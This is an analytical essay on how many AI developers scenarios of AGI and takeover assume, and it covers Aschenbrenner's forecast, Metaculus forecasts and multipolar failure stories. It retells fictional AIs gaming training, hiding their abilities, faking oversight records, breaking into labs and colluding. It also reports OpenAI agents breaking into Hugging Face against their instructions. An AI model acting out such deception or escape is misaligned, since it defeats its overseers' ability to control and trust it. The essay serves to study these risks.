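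The best reason for merging the labs, which Aschenbrenner mentions only briefly, is that a merged project could use its whole lead over China to work on safety. A lab that is two years ahead of China but only three weeks ahead of other American labs can't use the two years, because it would lose first place at home if it paused. *Situational Awareness* says that Western labs "will need to coordinate" if they want to use some of their lead for safety. A binding agreement among the labs could achieve the same, but Aschenbrenner doubts that regulators could keep up with an intelligence explosion in which the situation changes every week.

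Aschenbrenner warns against dismissing China by recalling that Google seemed far behind OpenAI in late 2022 but was a serious competitor a year and a half later. This comparison suggests that the allies would struggle to keep a two-year lead over a rich and determined follower. He also thinks China could build power stations and clusters faster than the United States can.

### What he predicts and what he recommends

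The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* writes that Aschenbrenner "both calls for and expects" a new Manhattan Project. This describes the series better than calling it a campaign for nationalisation, as some readers do. Dubach, for example, writes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that it calls for the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history.

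Aschenbrenner calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive". He forecasts that some form of government project will exist by 2027 or 2028, though it needn't involve literal nationalisation. He also recommends that the government start early, because a project that begins in the middle of an intelligence explosion will be chaotic, and by then secrets will already have been stolen. He calls the project the only sane option, but admits that he isn't confident the government would be competent.

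*Situational Awareness* uses many of the same arguments to predict a single government project and to recommend one: private companies can't resist Chinese spies, a chief executive shouldn't command the most powerful weapon in the world, and competing labs will cut corners on safety. These are reasons for the state to step in, but they support the forecast only if officials accept them in time and decide that a single project is the answer. The essay's evidence that they will is mostly Covid and the Manhattan Project, two cases in which the government eventually acted on a huge scale. It doesn't discuss cases in which the government saw a threat and did little.

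The parts of his concentration assumption have quite different support on the four-step scale:

| Part | What he supposes | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Leading labs before the merger | 2 or 3 | argued for, in a footnote |
| Gaps between American labs | they widen as labs stop publishing | argued for, without figures |
| Open models | a couple of years behind | reasons for a lag, but the length asserted |
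| Lead over China if secrets stay secure | years, worth 10 to 100 times more compute | close to modelled |
| Lead needed for safety | about 2 years | argued for, with a rough number |
| A government project by 2027 or 2028 | very likely | argued for by analogy |
| The labs' agreement to merge | "voluntary" | asserted |

Situational Awareness comes close to modelling the American lead over China, since a reader can recompute it. If algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, a two-year lead in secrets is equivalent to having roughly ten times more compute, and a four-year lead to having roughly a hundred times more. If the secrets leak after a year, the advantage shrinks to about threefold. Situational Awareness gives no such calculation for the merger of the American labs and leaves its details as "a story for another day".

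### Objections to the forecast

Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argues that the AGI date rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. A later date would delay the government project without removing the reasons for it, though it would also give the companies more time to grow and those behind them more time to catch up.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. One difference between the Manhattan Project and a merger of AI labs matters a lot for the number of developers. In 1941 no private company was about to build an atomic bomb, so the government could start a project without taking over anyone's business. AI companies already own or rent the chips, employ the researchers and sell products to millions of people, and their investors would have to agree to a merger or lose a lawsuit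 over it.

In March 2026 a reader of the series had Anthropic's model Claude check its main claims against the evidence then available. The reader supplied the prompts and framing, Claude did most of the analysis from web searches, and Google's model Gemini criticised the result twice. The result is a useful survey but hardly an expert assessment. Another reader then built a running scorecard, which rated three predictions as on track (AI capabilities, cluster growth and data centre spending). It left open the predictions of AGI by 2027 and the government project, and it marked the prediction about open models as wrong because the best open models were months behind the frontier rather than years.

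In the discussion, Claude called this Aschenbrenner's most consequential error. He had expected secret algorithms to give the United States a lasting advantage, but capable AI spread faster than he expected. The scorecard's builder wondered whether "wrong" was too harsh, because Aschenbrenner might have been right about the mechanism and wrong about the result. Labs did become more secretive, but developers can use a method called distillation to train a model on the outputs of a better one without stealing anything. If distillation explains why the open models kept up, guarding the weights and algorithms would not be enough to keep a two-year lead. The leading developer would also have to keep its best models from the public, which a government project could do more easily than companies that need customers. Distillation only works on models that others can query, though, so the lead in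 unreleased models may be longer.

The commenters also disagreed about whether China is in a race. One saw no arms race, because Chinese labs mostly distil American models, have no competitive chips and have not, as far as anyone knows, stolen weights for the state. Claude replied that the Chinese company DeepSeek had made real improvements to model design, that both governments describe AI as a strategic contest, and that a court had convicted a former Google engineer of stealing chip secrets in January 2026. Another commenter thought Chinese companies had become much more competitive since 2024, which fits the forecast, but saw little sign of a state effort to build AGI. The Chinese government had even discouraged imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, apparently to help Huawei.

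That last point weakens the case for a merged American project the most. Aschenbrenner expects a huge Chinese state effort to help push Washington to act. Several Chinese companies a few months behind could put American labs under just as much pressure, but they would alarm officials less because they look like ordinary commercial competition.

### The government project up to December 2026

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, soon took up the idea and recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) credits Aschenbrenner with bringing the idea into the mainstream. It warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure, and that Chinese spies have almost certainly got into every frontier lab already.

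Aschenbrenner complained that hardly anyone was working out how such a project should run. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) takes up part of that work, proposing risk thresholds beyond which development must stop, emergency pauses that either technical staff or leaders can trigger, and protected channels for dissent. These safeguards matter more when there is only one project, because if its managers make a mistake, no other developer can continue more carefully.

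Project Stargate, a plan for giant data centres in Texas, belongs to OpenAI and its commercial partners, so it expands OpenAI without merging it with other labs. The New Atlantis nevertheless describes it as a step towards a Manhattan Project.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an event much like one of the frightening demonstrations Aschenbrenner described, although Hugging Face is a smaller target than the critical systems he had in mind. Afterwards over 1,300 employees of frontier labs called for the industry to slow down, and several chief executives backed similar calls. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each developer agreed to embed outside evaluators in its own labs, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column that favors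 this over regulation. The accord made the companies easier to inspect but did not merge them.

Townhall also mentions a petition for an antitrust exemption, presumably so that developers could coordinate on safety without breaking competition law. Companies that expected to merge soon would hardly need one. Several developers have promised $2.4 billion of computing power to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme. This is the closest they have come to pooling resources under the government, but the programme applies AI to science, and the sum is about 2 per cent of the $100 billion that Aschenbrenner thinks an AGI cluster might cost.

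In the following weeks, politicians and columnists mostly asked for measures other than a merger. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence (Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*). Nationalisation had supporters, but it was not yet policy when Ackerman (2026) argued for it at the end of October in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes milder proposals, including public control of some computing power and "golden shares" that would let governments veto company decisions when public safety is at risk. All of these proposals could be adopted without merging the labs.

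By December 2026 the American developers were still separate companies. Aschenbrenner's forecast runs until 2028, so it can still come true. The first serious scare did not lead to a government project, though a worse incident or proof that China had stolen a leading model might change minds quickly. Even so, he gives officials no clear reason to choose a merger over inspectors, a pause or a veto.

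## Takeover stories about a single company's AI

Aschenbrenner expects several American labs to merge into one project, whereas many stories of AI takeover have only one developer from the start. The essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) uses "monotheism" for a future in which one AI controls everything and "polytheism" for one in which many AIs of roughly equal power coexist for a long time. According to the essay, most writing on AI has until recently assumed monotheism, often without arguing for it.

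Ajeya Cotra published a detailed story in 2022 in which a single company's AI takes over, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares included another in a 2025 book. All three writers also comment on what difference other AIs would make.

### Magma and Alex

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra imagines a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex to do everything a scientist can do at a computer. To explore what would happen if companies took only the obvious precautions, she assumes that they keep training the most powerful models they can, that today's basic training method keeps working as models grow, and that safety work covers everyday behaviour but not takeover. If all three hold, she thinks a takeover is more likely than not.

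Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate people. It then practises a huge range of tasks, with rewards from human judges or automatic scores. This teaches Alex to do whatever looks good to the judges. Honest, helpful work usually looks good, but when the judges are wrong about something, agreeing with them earns more reward than correcting them. Alex understands that it is a model in training and can work out what the judges want to see. Cotra calls using this understanding to get reward "playing the training game". Magma penalises the bad behaviour it finds, and Alex learns to avoid the behaviour that Magma can find.

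Magma then puts hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex to work on research. The copies design better chips, earn money to buy more hardware and improve their own software, so they soon become more numerous and more capable. They fit decades of innovation into months. Magma's staff can no longer follow the details and have to reward the copies for crude results such as rising profits. Eventually the copies can expect more reward from a takeover than from obedience. They could seize the data centre that records their rewards, coerce the people who enter the rewards, or feed the staff faked records. Cotra thinks a model that cared about something other than reward would probably also try to escape human control.

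The story has no named competitor and no figure for Magma's lead. Cotra lists four simplifications: Alex learns everything in one giant training run, there is a clean line between the lab and deployment, AI hasn't yet changed the world much, and one general model does the work of many specialised ones. The list doesn't include the story's premise of a single company.

She acknowledges that the story is unlikely in this exact form. She expects slower progress, more specialised models and years of experience with weaker systems in use. When she wrote, she gave transformative AI (AI that sets off an explosion in science and technology) more than a 5 per cent chance of arriving within ten years, and she thought an early arrival would look more like the Magma story. She also thinks her arguments would mostly apply to the slower cases. In a footnote, she says the most important possible exception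 is a world that already has several models almost as intelligent as Alex, which might supervise Alex better than people could. She doubts that anyone could easily turn this into a working plan, and she doesn't know how much time there would be to try.

Magma's own earlier models might be enough to serve as the near-equal models. A rival's model would have one advantage as a supervisor, though, because it comes from a separate training run and so is less likely to share any odd goals Alex picked up.

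### What a rival would change for Magma

Other developers do affect Magma's decisions. Cotra expects that if anyone can build enormously powerful AI, somebody will race to do it, perhaps an authoritarian government, and everyone else will feel some pressure to get there first. Magma could shut Alex down if it caught Alex trying to seize power, but Cotra notes that without a very long lead, somebody else would probably just deploy a similar system, perhaps a more dangerous one. The other developers do nothing when Alex takes over, even though they are close enough to keep Magma from stopping.

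The speed of progress might explain this. If the copies of Alex work fast enough, a company only a few months behind could be too weak to interfere. However, Cotra also estimates that it would take something like two to five years to get from the first deployment to technology that could support a galaxy-wide civilisation. A follower three months behind would deploy its own millions of copies very early in that period. Whether it could still interfere depends on how soon Alex tries to take over, and the story doesn't give a date for that.

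If a follower with a similar model does exist, its model could check Alex's work for deception before deployment. As long as humans control the rewards, a reward-seeking model has a good reason to expose Alex. It also has a reason to make convincing false accusations if the judges can't tell them from true ones. Cotra mentions schemes in which copies of one model earn rewards for pointing out each other's lies, and thinks all of them would need a lot of care.

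After deployment, another company's system would weaken Alex's plan to fake the records more than its other plans, because faking them only works if Alex controls everything people see of its activities. The other system could monitor chip orders, payments and network traffic from outside, so Alex would have to deceive it, sabotage it or make a deal with it. Taking a data centre by force would also be harder if a government had a similarly capable system to help retake it.

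The second system would be unlikely to stay on the human side for long. Its developer probably used the same training method, so it would be playing the training game too. It would gain from reporting Alex while people could reward it, but much less once it expected them to lose. A system close behind Alex might therefore stop it, delay it or join it. The number of developers affects whether Alex would succeed in taking over, but not Cotra's argument that it would want to.

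### Galvanic and Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares tell their takeover story in the second part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, the story opens in the near future, when a company called Galvanic finishes training an advanced reasoning model, Sable.

AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the book's description of Sable, an AI that has a long-term memory and reasons mostly in long lists of numbers instead of words. Sable performs better the more machines it runs on, and the book compares it to 200,000 brains that share their memories. In sixteen hours on 200,000 GPUs (the chips that run AI), it produces more than a trillion of these lists. If each were worth one English word, a person would need about 14,000 years to think them all.

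Galvanic gives Sable a large set of mathematics problems. Sable thinks so much about how to think that its reasoning turns into something like a new language, and a safety measure fails to raise an alarm. Sable knows that Galvanic will train it further on its answers, so it solves a few problems while repeating the thoughts it wants its future versions to have. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, but holds back because a proof would attract attention.

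Galvanic then makes a smaller version, Sable-mini. Instances of Sable break into the company and replace Sable-mini's weights with ones Sable has chosen. Sable later builds an obedient system that specialises in biomedicine, and a global pandemic follows.

The book mentions o3 and Anthropic's Claude as earlier systems, so OpenAI and Anthropic exist in Sable's world. No other AI in the story is as smart as Sable.

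### Why Yudkowsky and Soares chose one AI

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote about only one AI as smart as Sable partly because they think that is realistic and partly because it made the story easier to write, as they explain in *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?* on the book's website.

To argue that their scenario is realistic, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional Go player without a handicap, was basically alone in its class when it came out, and so was ChatGPT. Other companies had similar systems and caught up later, but small differences can still have huge effects. A nuclear chain reaction that starts with 1,000 neutrons has about 130 after 100 rounds if each neutron leads to 0.98 new ones, and about 7,200 if each leads to 1.02. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare chimpanzees with humans, whose brains are similar but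 whose effects on the world are not. Their best guess is that a similar boundary separates today's AI from AI that can develop its own technology, and that one system will cross it first.

They admit that the boundary may not exist, and that competing companies may improve their AIs in lockstep. But a story about that would need details about factions of AIs and their politics, which they think would distract readers. They also think it matters little for the later stages whether one AI or several carry out the plan.

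AlphaGo and ChatGPT are good evidence that one company can be first, but much weaker evidence that it will stay alone, as Google's recovery after ChatGPT suggests. The chain reaction analogy has the same weakness, since a second reaction that reaches 1.02 a month later will also explode. To stay alone, Sable has to cross the boundary and gain power over the other developers before any of them crosses it too. The website's answer doesn't give Sable's lead in months, so readers can't check whether it would have enough time.

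The story's slow pace makes it harder to assume that no rival catches up. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and Sable might then have become superintelligent almost at once, leaving rivals hardly any time. In the slow version, each month of Sable's expansion gives a competitor another month to finish a similar system. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly reply that a reader who worries about rivals should imagine the fast version, but that reader would then lose most of the intermediate steps that make the story easy to believe.

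Yudkowsky and Soares also made Galvanic fairly careful, to give Sable a challenge. They expect the most reckless companies to be much worse (*Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*). If so, a rival that crossed the boundary soon after Galvanic might well have weaker safeguards, and its AI would be more likely to escape too than to guard against Sable.

### How easily another company could build Sable

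In the book, Sable is special partly because of a training method that nobody has used before. A secret method is a decent reason for one company to be alone at the front, at least until it leaks or someone else finds it. Hardware is a weaker reason. If Sable's GPUs are H100s, it needs less than a tenth of the hardware OpenBrain has in *AI 2027*, and several companies could afford that.

AI in Context, the video programme behind 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, retold the story in a 40-minute video without the new method. In this version, Sable reasons in words, runs as many separate copies and retrains itself. The makers wanted to show that more capable versions of current technology might be enough for a dangerous scenario, without major breakthroughs.

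That makes the story relevant to more companies, but removes the best explanation for why the others don't have a system like Sable. A system made from widely known methods would probably have competitors within months.

### What Sable would need to do about a rival

Sable's secrecy depends on the lack of rivals more than the plot suggests. Holding back the Riemann proof helps Sable avoid attention only if no other company's model publishes one. If a rival's model did, Galvanic might decide that Sable was worse at mathematics, but it would probably test Sable harder to find out why it had failed.

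Sable-mini could have become a rival too, and Sable dealt with it by breaking in and replacing its weights. To do the same to other companies, Sable would have to get past each one's security. If each attempt independently had a 90 per cent chance of succeeding unnoticed, Sable would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding unnoticed at five companies in a row. It might get better with practice, but one discovery could put the other companies on alert.

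Waiting would also be risky. Sable gets stronger with time, but the chance that someone finishes an AI that could stop it also grows. It could wait if it had no rivals, but several close followers might push it to act before it was ready. A failed attempt could be the warning people need, though Cotra expects a company like Magma to penalise the behaviour, which would teach the AI to be more patient next time.

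| | Magma and Alex | Galvanic and Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Other developers | exist, unnamed | exist, but none has an AI as smart as Sable |
| Lead | no figure | no figure in months; a boundary that Sable crosses first |
| Why no rival interferes | not explained; fast progress might explain it | Sable is alone past the boundary |
| Where a rival could interfere | checking Alex before deployment; exposing faked records | while Sable hides its abilities and expands |
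| Support for a single AI | convenience | argued for, and partly convenience |
| The writers on several AIs | near-equal models might help supervise Alex | makes little difference later in the story |

### Would rival AIs protect people?

Even if Alex and Sable want control, they might not get it in a world with several equally capable AIs. The others would lose if one AI took everything, so they would have a reason to stop it. AIs living alongside each other would also need property rules, which might protect people too.

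Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* that AIs could cooperate and leave humans out. An AI that takes things from people needn't look like a thief to other AIs, just as a farmer who takes a hen's eggs doesn't to his neighbours. AIs might be able to inspect each other's minds to check whether they can trust each other. If that proved too hard, they could redesign themselves to be easier to read, or jointly build a new AI that they all trusted, as the American and Chinese systems do in *AI 2027*'s race ending. Humans couldn't join such a deal because they couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

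They also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. They predict that the humans would soon hold almost all the real power, whatever the law said. Even if the humans were bitterly divided, the mice would be no better off.

This is a good argument about a world in which AIs are already far more capable than people. A balance of power protects those who can hurt the others, and people might no longer be able to hurt anyone. The main exception, which Yudkowsky and Soares mention, is that one of the AIs might already care about humans, so the number of developers still matters somewhat even late in the story. If each of four developers had an independent 10 per cent chance of building such an AI, the chance of at least one would be 34 per cent. Real developers use similar methods, so their chances aren't independent, and the AI that cared might be too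 weak to bargain for much.

The argument is weaker for the early stages. When Sable starts to scheme, it can influence its own training only by repeating certain thoughts while it solves problems. It is far from being able to redesign itself so that an outsider can verify its intentions. To propose a deal, it would have to reveal its plans to another company's system, which might report it. People would still control the data centres and the rewards, so a report could make a difference if the rival's system recognised the danger and its developer acted on the warning.

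There is little direct evidence on whether AIs from different companies would cooperate in this way. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 worked together against their instructions, but they all came from one developer. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably count them as a single AI, since they use the term for any group of systems that work toward the same end and don't seriously compete. AIs from several companies that agreed to pool their goals would come close to meeting that definition too, so a takeover by "one AI" could start with AIs from several developers.

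## Takeover stories that involve many developers

Alex and Sable were each built by a single company. Paul Christiano, Andrew Critch and a group led by Jan Kulveit have each written a detailed account of a loss of control in which thousands of firms and governments hand decisions over to AI, and no one system or company is responsible.

Writers often call such scenarios "multipolar", meaning that several AI-enabled powers exist side by side. Most of the powers in these stories are only deployers, which put copies of a model to work. A thousand competing deployers could all be customers of the one developer that trained the model.

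### Christiano: measurable goals and influence-seeking systems

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes two ways to lose control of AI. He doubts that catastrophe will instead begin with one malicious AI surprising its creators.

The first starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals people can measure quickly. A campaign can test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't test in the same way whether voting for Alice would be good for Bob. Companies therefore use AI to increase profits, police forces use it to reduce reported crime, and legislators use it to look helpful to constituents. As the AI improves, these measures stop matching what people wanted. Companies make money by manipulating customers, and the police lower reported crime by suppressing complaints. For a while people correct the worst cases,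 but eventually the system becomes too complex for them to reason about, so they give that job to AI as well, with another measurable goal.

A country that puts on the brakes falls behind economically and militarily. People elsewhere are getting richer and can't agree that anything is wrong.

In Christiano's second story, training sometimes produces a system that seeks influence for its own sake. It performs well in training because that is a good way to gain influence, so its developers can't easily tell it from a system with the intended goals. People can weed out such systems only if they understand the systems better than the systems understand people. Once AI is too sophisticated for that, AI systems have to do the checking, and they may seek influence too. The influence-seeking systems behave well until society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. Then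 a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off the first failures, which set off others.

Christiano doesn't say how many developers either story involves. He writes that influence-seeking is a worry whether the reasoning happens in one computer or across a whole economy. If AI improves fast enough, he expects the same basic problems to occur inside a single AI lab, without wide deployment.

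The number of AIs may also fall during the story. Commenting on the essay, Wei Dai suggested that AI-managed companies could merge much more easily than human ones, because AIs can become copies of each other. Some countries might forbid such mergers for safety, while others let one AI run their whole economy to gain an advantage, and that AI could eventually overpower everyone else. Christiano replied that this would make the risks he described worse without changing their broad outline.

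### Critch: the Production Web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) focuses on competition. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result whoever carries out its steps. Critch compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it matters little who walks in front.

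His main story, the Production Web, has five steps:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Several competing technology companies use it to make management software.
2. The software turns out to do almost all of a manager's job. Firms in nearly every industry adopt it, and those that keep deciding things the old way fall behind.
3. The most automated firms, in sectors such as construction, materials and utilities, trade with each other until they need nothing from outside. They switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and regulators lose the paper trail.
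4. People receive a wealth of cheap goods, so it is nearly impossible to show a court that the firms do harm. Even the firms' own boards can't tell whether the firms still serve people or merely appease them.
5. By the time people agree that the firms' goals threaten their survival, the facilities are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. The firms gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

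Critch retells the story twice, once with engineers losing their jobs before managers and once with banks that automate themselves and keep up. In the banking version, governments demand detailed reports from the firms. Some countries loosen their rules to attract business, and their economies boom, so stricter countries must follow or fall behind. All three versions end in extinction. If one firm refused to automate, or its AI were better behaved, another firm would take its place in the web. Critch concludes that fixing or shutting down particular AI systems or companies won't be enough, and might be harder than changing the conditions under which they all compete.

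These versions change who loses their job first and how the banks respond, but keep the published algorithm and the competing suppliers. A faster version changes those too. The fictional company CoinMart releases free bargaining software to promote its digital currency, and other people use it to set up autonomous organisations that broker deals for profit. There are five by day 30 and dozens by day 60. At the beginning of the second year, three of them start covering the Earth with factories. The story begins with one developer, but the number grows as many of the organisations start their own AI research.

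In Critch's Flash War, two countries each develop AI to monitor the other's weapons, and each threatens all-out retaliation against any attack. One system malfunctions, and everyone dies. Putting human officers in the loop doesn't help, because the system gives them false information.

### Kulveit and colleagues: institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) builds on both Christiano and Critch, but its argument doesn't depend on any AI scheming. It starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This dependence protects people, as does the control they have through voting and choosing what to buy.

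AI weakens the protection by replacing human work and thought. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, which summarises and extends the argument, gives a possible sequence. A financial firm's AI traders beat human ones, and politicians win elections with AI advisers, so their competitors adopt AI too. Later a company's board rejects its AI's advice and the share price collapses, because the AI had the better strategy. Officials find they don't understand the systems running public services well enough to change them, and the harm becomes visible only after that.

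A firm that keeps people in charge is slower and has higher costs, and a state that does so risks falling behind other states. Protecting one part of society is also difficult, because the parts affect each other. For example, even if a government still listens to voters, AI-run companies may shape both its budget and what the voters read. Kulveit and colleagues think that, in the extreme case, people could lose their influence permanently.

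Their argument requires competing institutions and AI that can replace people at an attractive price, but not a particular number of developers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI risks, labels gradual loss of control "multi-agent". However, its pathway runs from capable AI to widespread use, then to lost jobs and people who can't afford basic needs, and a single supplier could cause all of that.

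### Many developers or many copies

If one developer supplied all the management software in the Production Web, the pressure to automate would be about the same. A building firm that kept its human managers would still lose contracts to a rival that used the software. The pressure comes from competition between the firms that deploy the software, even if they all use copies of one model.

Christiano made a related point on the podcast AXRP (2021), where he imagined 100 billion AI employees doing the world's work. He argued that once people have delegated that much, the employees together are much more powerful than humans and could stop anyone from reversing the decision. The argument would hold just as well if all the employees were copies of one model.

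A sole developer could prevent the outcome by refusing to sell software that replaces top managers, because its customers would have no other supplier. The claim that no single firm can prevent the outcome therefore holds for deployers in all these stories, but for developers only if customers have an alternative. A second developer with a similar product would be enough, as would an openly released model like CoinMart's software, because nobody can take back the copies.

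The sole developer would have to act early, though. After a few years, withdrawing its models might shut down hospitals, banks and power stations, and no government would allow that. It would also have to give up a lot of money while its customers were happy. A developer with no competitors would lose less by holding back, but it would still need a reason to do so.

| Story | Who uses the AI | Developers in the text | Would one developer be enough? |
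|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, measurable goals | companies, police, legislators | no number | yes |
| Christiano, influence-seeking | the same, and armies | no number | yes, and failures might be more alike |
| Critch, Production Web | firms in nearly every industry | several, with one published algorithm | yes, if it keeps selling |
| Critch, CoinMart | autonomous organisations | one, later many | yes |
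| Critch, Flash War | two hostile countries | two | unlikely, since enemies rarely share a supplier |
| Kulveit and colleagues | firms, governments, media | no number | yes, if it keeps selling |

Christiano's second story might even be worse with only one developer, because copies of one model may fail together. Every police force, bank and army would depend on a model with the same hidden desire for influence. With five developers, some models might not have that desire. How much this helps depends on how often training produces models that seek influence, which Christiano says he doesn't know. Even with several developers, a shared crisis could make unrelated systems fail together.

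However, in the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano agreed that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems if there are fewer of them and more human work goes into each deployment. Having fewer developers would help only if it meant fewer different systems. If one company customised its model for 10,000 clients, people would still have nearly as much to check.

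### Would aligned AI prevent these outcomes?

In the discussion of Critch's post, Christiano and others objected that the firms' AIs must be misaligned in the ordinary sense. An aligned AI chief executive would tell its board what was happening and keep using the firm's wealth for its shareholders, so it is unclear why the shareholders end up with nothing. Competition by itself makes firms produce a lot, but it doesn't determine who gets the proceeds.

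Critch replied that the AI might start out well aligned. At first the board meets with it regularly to correct its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to manage without them, even though the AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board wishes the others would stop giving up these meetings, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly because of antitrust law. Christiano answered that an AI which keeps its board content while drifting away from what the board wants is a central example of misalignment.

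Part of this dispute is about the word, and the rest is about how much growth an actor gives up by keeping human values in a competitive economy. Christiano thinks it gives up very little. In his example, the average participant saves 99 per cent of its income and one that cares about people saves 95 per cent. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the caring participant's share would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the fall is only about a third, which strengthens his case. Critch worried about an earlier period, in which a culture that drops human concerns gains small advantages that add up before anyone regulates it. He didn't give a figure for the advantage, so it's hard to say which effect is larger.

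Carl Shulman, another participant, raised the objection that depends most on the number of actors. By his figures in 2021, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion of a world economy of over $130 trillion, China produced over $14 trillion, and the AI industry was even more concentrated. AI advisers that were honest with their own governments would warn the leaders of these powers that unregulated competition was going to kill them. Shulman argued that the powers are few enough to reach a deal and strong enough to impose it on their companies, though he added that this might change if AI let small firms and countries match the great powers.

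Critch gave at least a 10 per cent chance this century to a race in which two or more cultures give up control of their technology until humanity dies out, and at most about 3 per cent to a takeover by a single power. These are personal judgements, but they make the story with several actors at least three times as likely.

Shulman's argument works well against the Production Web, because every government wants to avoid extinction. It works less well against gradual disempowerment. An honest adviser might tell a president that citizens will have less influence in twenty years, and the president might not mind. An ordinary worker's adviser could explain why the worker's job was disappearing but couldn't save it.

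The first argument 80,000 Hours lists against worrying about gradual disempowerment is that advanced AI may help people deal with the problem, and it says it is very uncertain how likely the scenarios are. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to develop AI delegates that represent people's interests and still keep up with competitors, which they don't expect to happen by default. If one developer supplied everyone's delegate, the delegates might coordinate more easily, but any bias in the model would affect everyone's advice at once.

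*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the accounts by Kulveit and colleagues and by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption is safer with many developers than with few, because progress continues unless all of them stop. But models already on sale would still replace workers, so an interruption might slow a gradual takeover without ending it.

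In Epoch AI's naive illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic come to hold most of the world's AI-relevant compute. Firms everywhere could then be competing to automate with models rented from two companies. Everything Kulveit and colleagues describe could still happen, but a government that wanted to slow it down would have only two main suppliers to regulate.

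## Forecasting questions on who will build AGI first

Scenario writers follow one real or invented company, while forecasting platforms collect probabilities for each company that might build AGI first. Metaculus combines people's forecasts into one figure. On prediction markets, people trade contracts, using real money on Kalshi and Polymarket and play money on Manifold. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens costs 30 cents, traders think the chance of that event is about 30 per cent.

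A platform "resolves" a question when it declares the answer. This is easy when the question has a near deadline. For example, Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* resolved to No. A question about who will build AGI first cannot be resolved until someone has built it.

### Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI on Metaculus

Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) opened on 7 August 2025 and closes at the end of 2075. Forecasters divide 100 per cent among six options, including "Other". They consider Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, the most likely.

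| | November 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 34.6% | 33.1% |
| OpenAI | 21.2% | 21.6% |
| Anthropic | 18.2% | 26.4% |
| The three other options together | 26.0% | 18.9% |
| Number of forecasters | 61 | 78 |

Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI on Metaculus by June 2026. It gained 8 percentage points, nearly all from the smaller options, which lost 7. Forecasters therefore became more confident that Alphabet, Anthropic or OpenAI would build AGI first (81 per cent, up from 74), but less sure which of them would. Alphabet, the favourite, has only a one in three chance. The number of Metaculus forecasters had grown to 98 by late October 2026.

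### About four candidates

The effective number of candidates summarises such a forecast in one figure. It is one divided by the sum of the squared probabilities, and that sum is the chance that two independent draws from the forecast produce the same winner. When n candidates are equally likely, the effective number is n. For example, if four companies each have a 25 per cent chance, two draws match a quarter of the time, and the effective number is four.

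In June 2026 "Other" had 10.5 per cent, and the last two options shared the remaining 8.4 per cent. If they split it equally, the sum is:

0.331² + 0.264² + 0.216² + 0.105² + 0.042² + 0.042² = 0.2405

One divided by 0.2405 gives an effective number of about 4.2. If one of the last two options had the whole 8.4 per cent, the effective number would be 4.1. "Other" covers many possible developers, but splitting its share equally among ten companies would raise the effective number only to 4.3.

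The November 2025 figures give an effective number of between 4.2 and 4.5, depending on how 26 per cent was split among the smaller options. Anthropic's rise changed the ranking but left the effective number at about four.

### A close race or an unknown runaway leader

The effective number of about four companies measures how unsure forecasters are about which company will build AGI first, not how many companies they expect to be close together when it arrives. They could be just as unsure if they expected one company to be far ahead.

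Forecasts of who will build AGI first can be identical for worlds with different numbers of leading developers. Suppose four companies will reach AGI within a few weeks of each other, in an order that depends on luck. Each has a 25 per cent chance of being first. Now suppose instead that one of the four will make a discovery in 2028 that puts it two years ahead, but nobody can tell which one. Each company's chance is still 25 per cent, though this world has one leading developer rather than four.

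| | Lead of a few weeks | Lead of two years |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters know who will win | effective number 1 | effective number 1 |
| Four companies seem equally likely to win | effective number 4 | effective number 4 |

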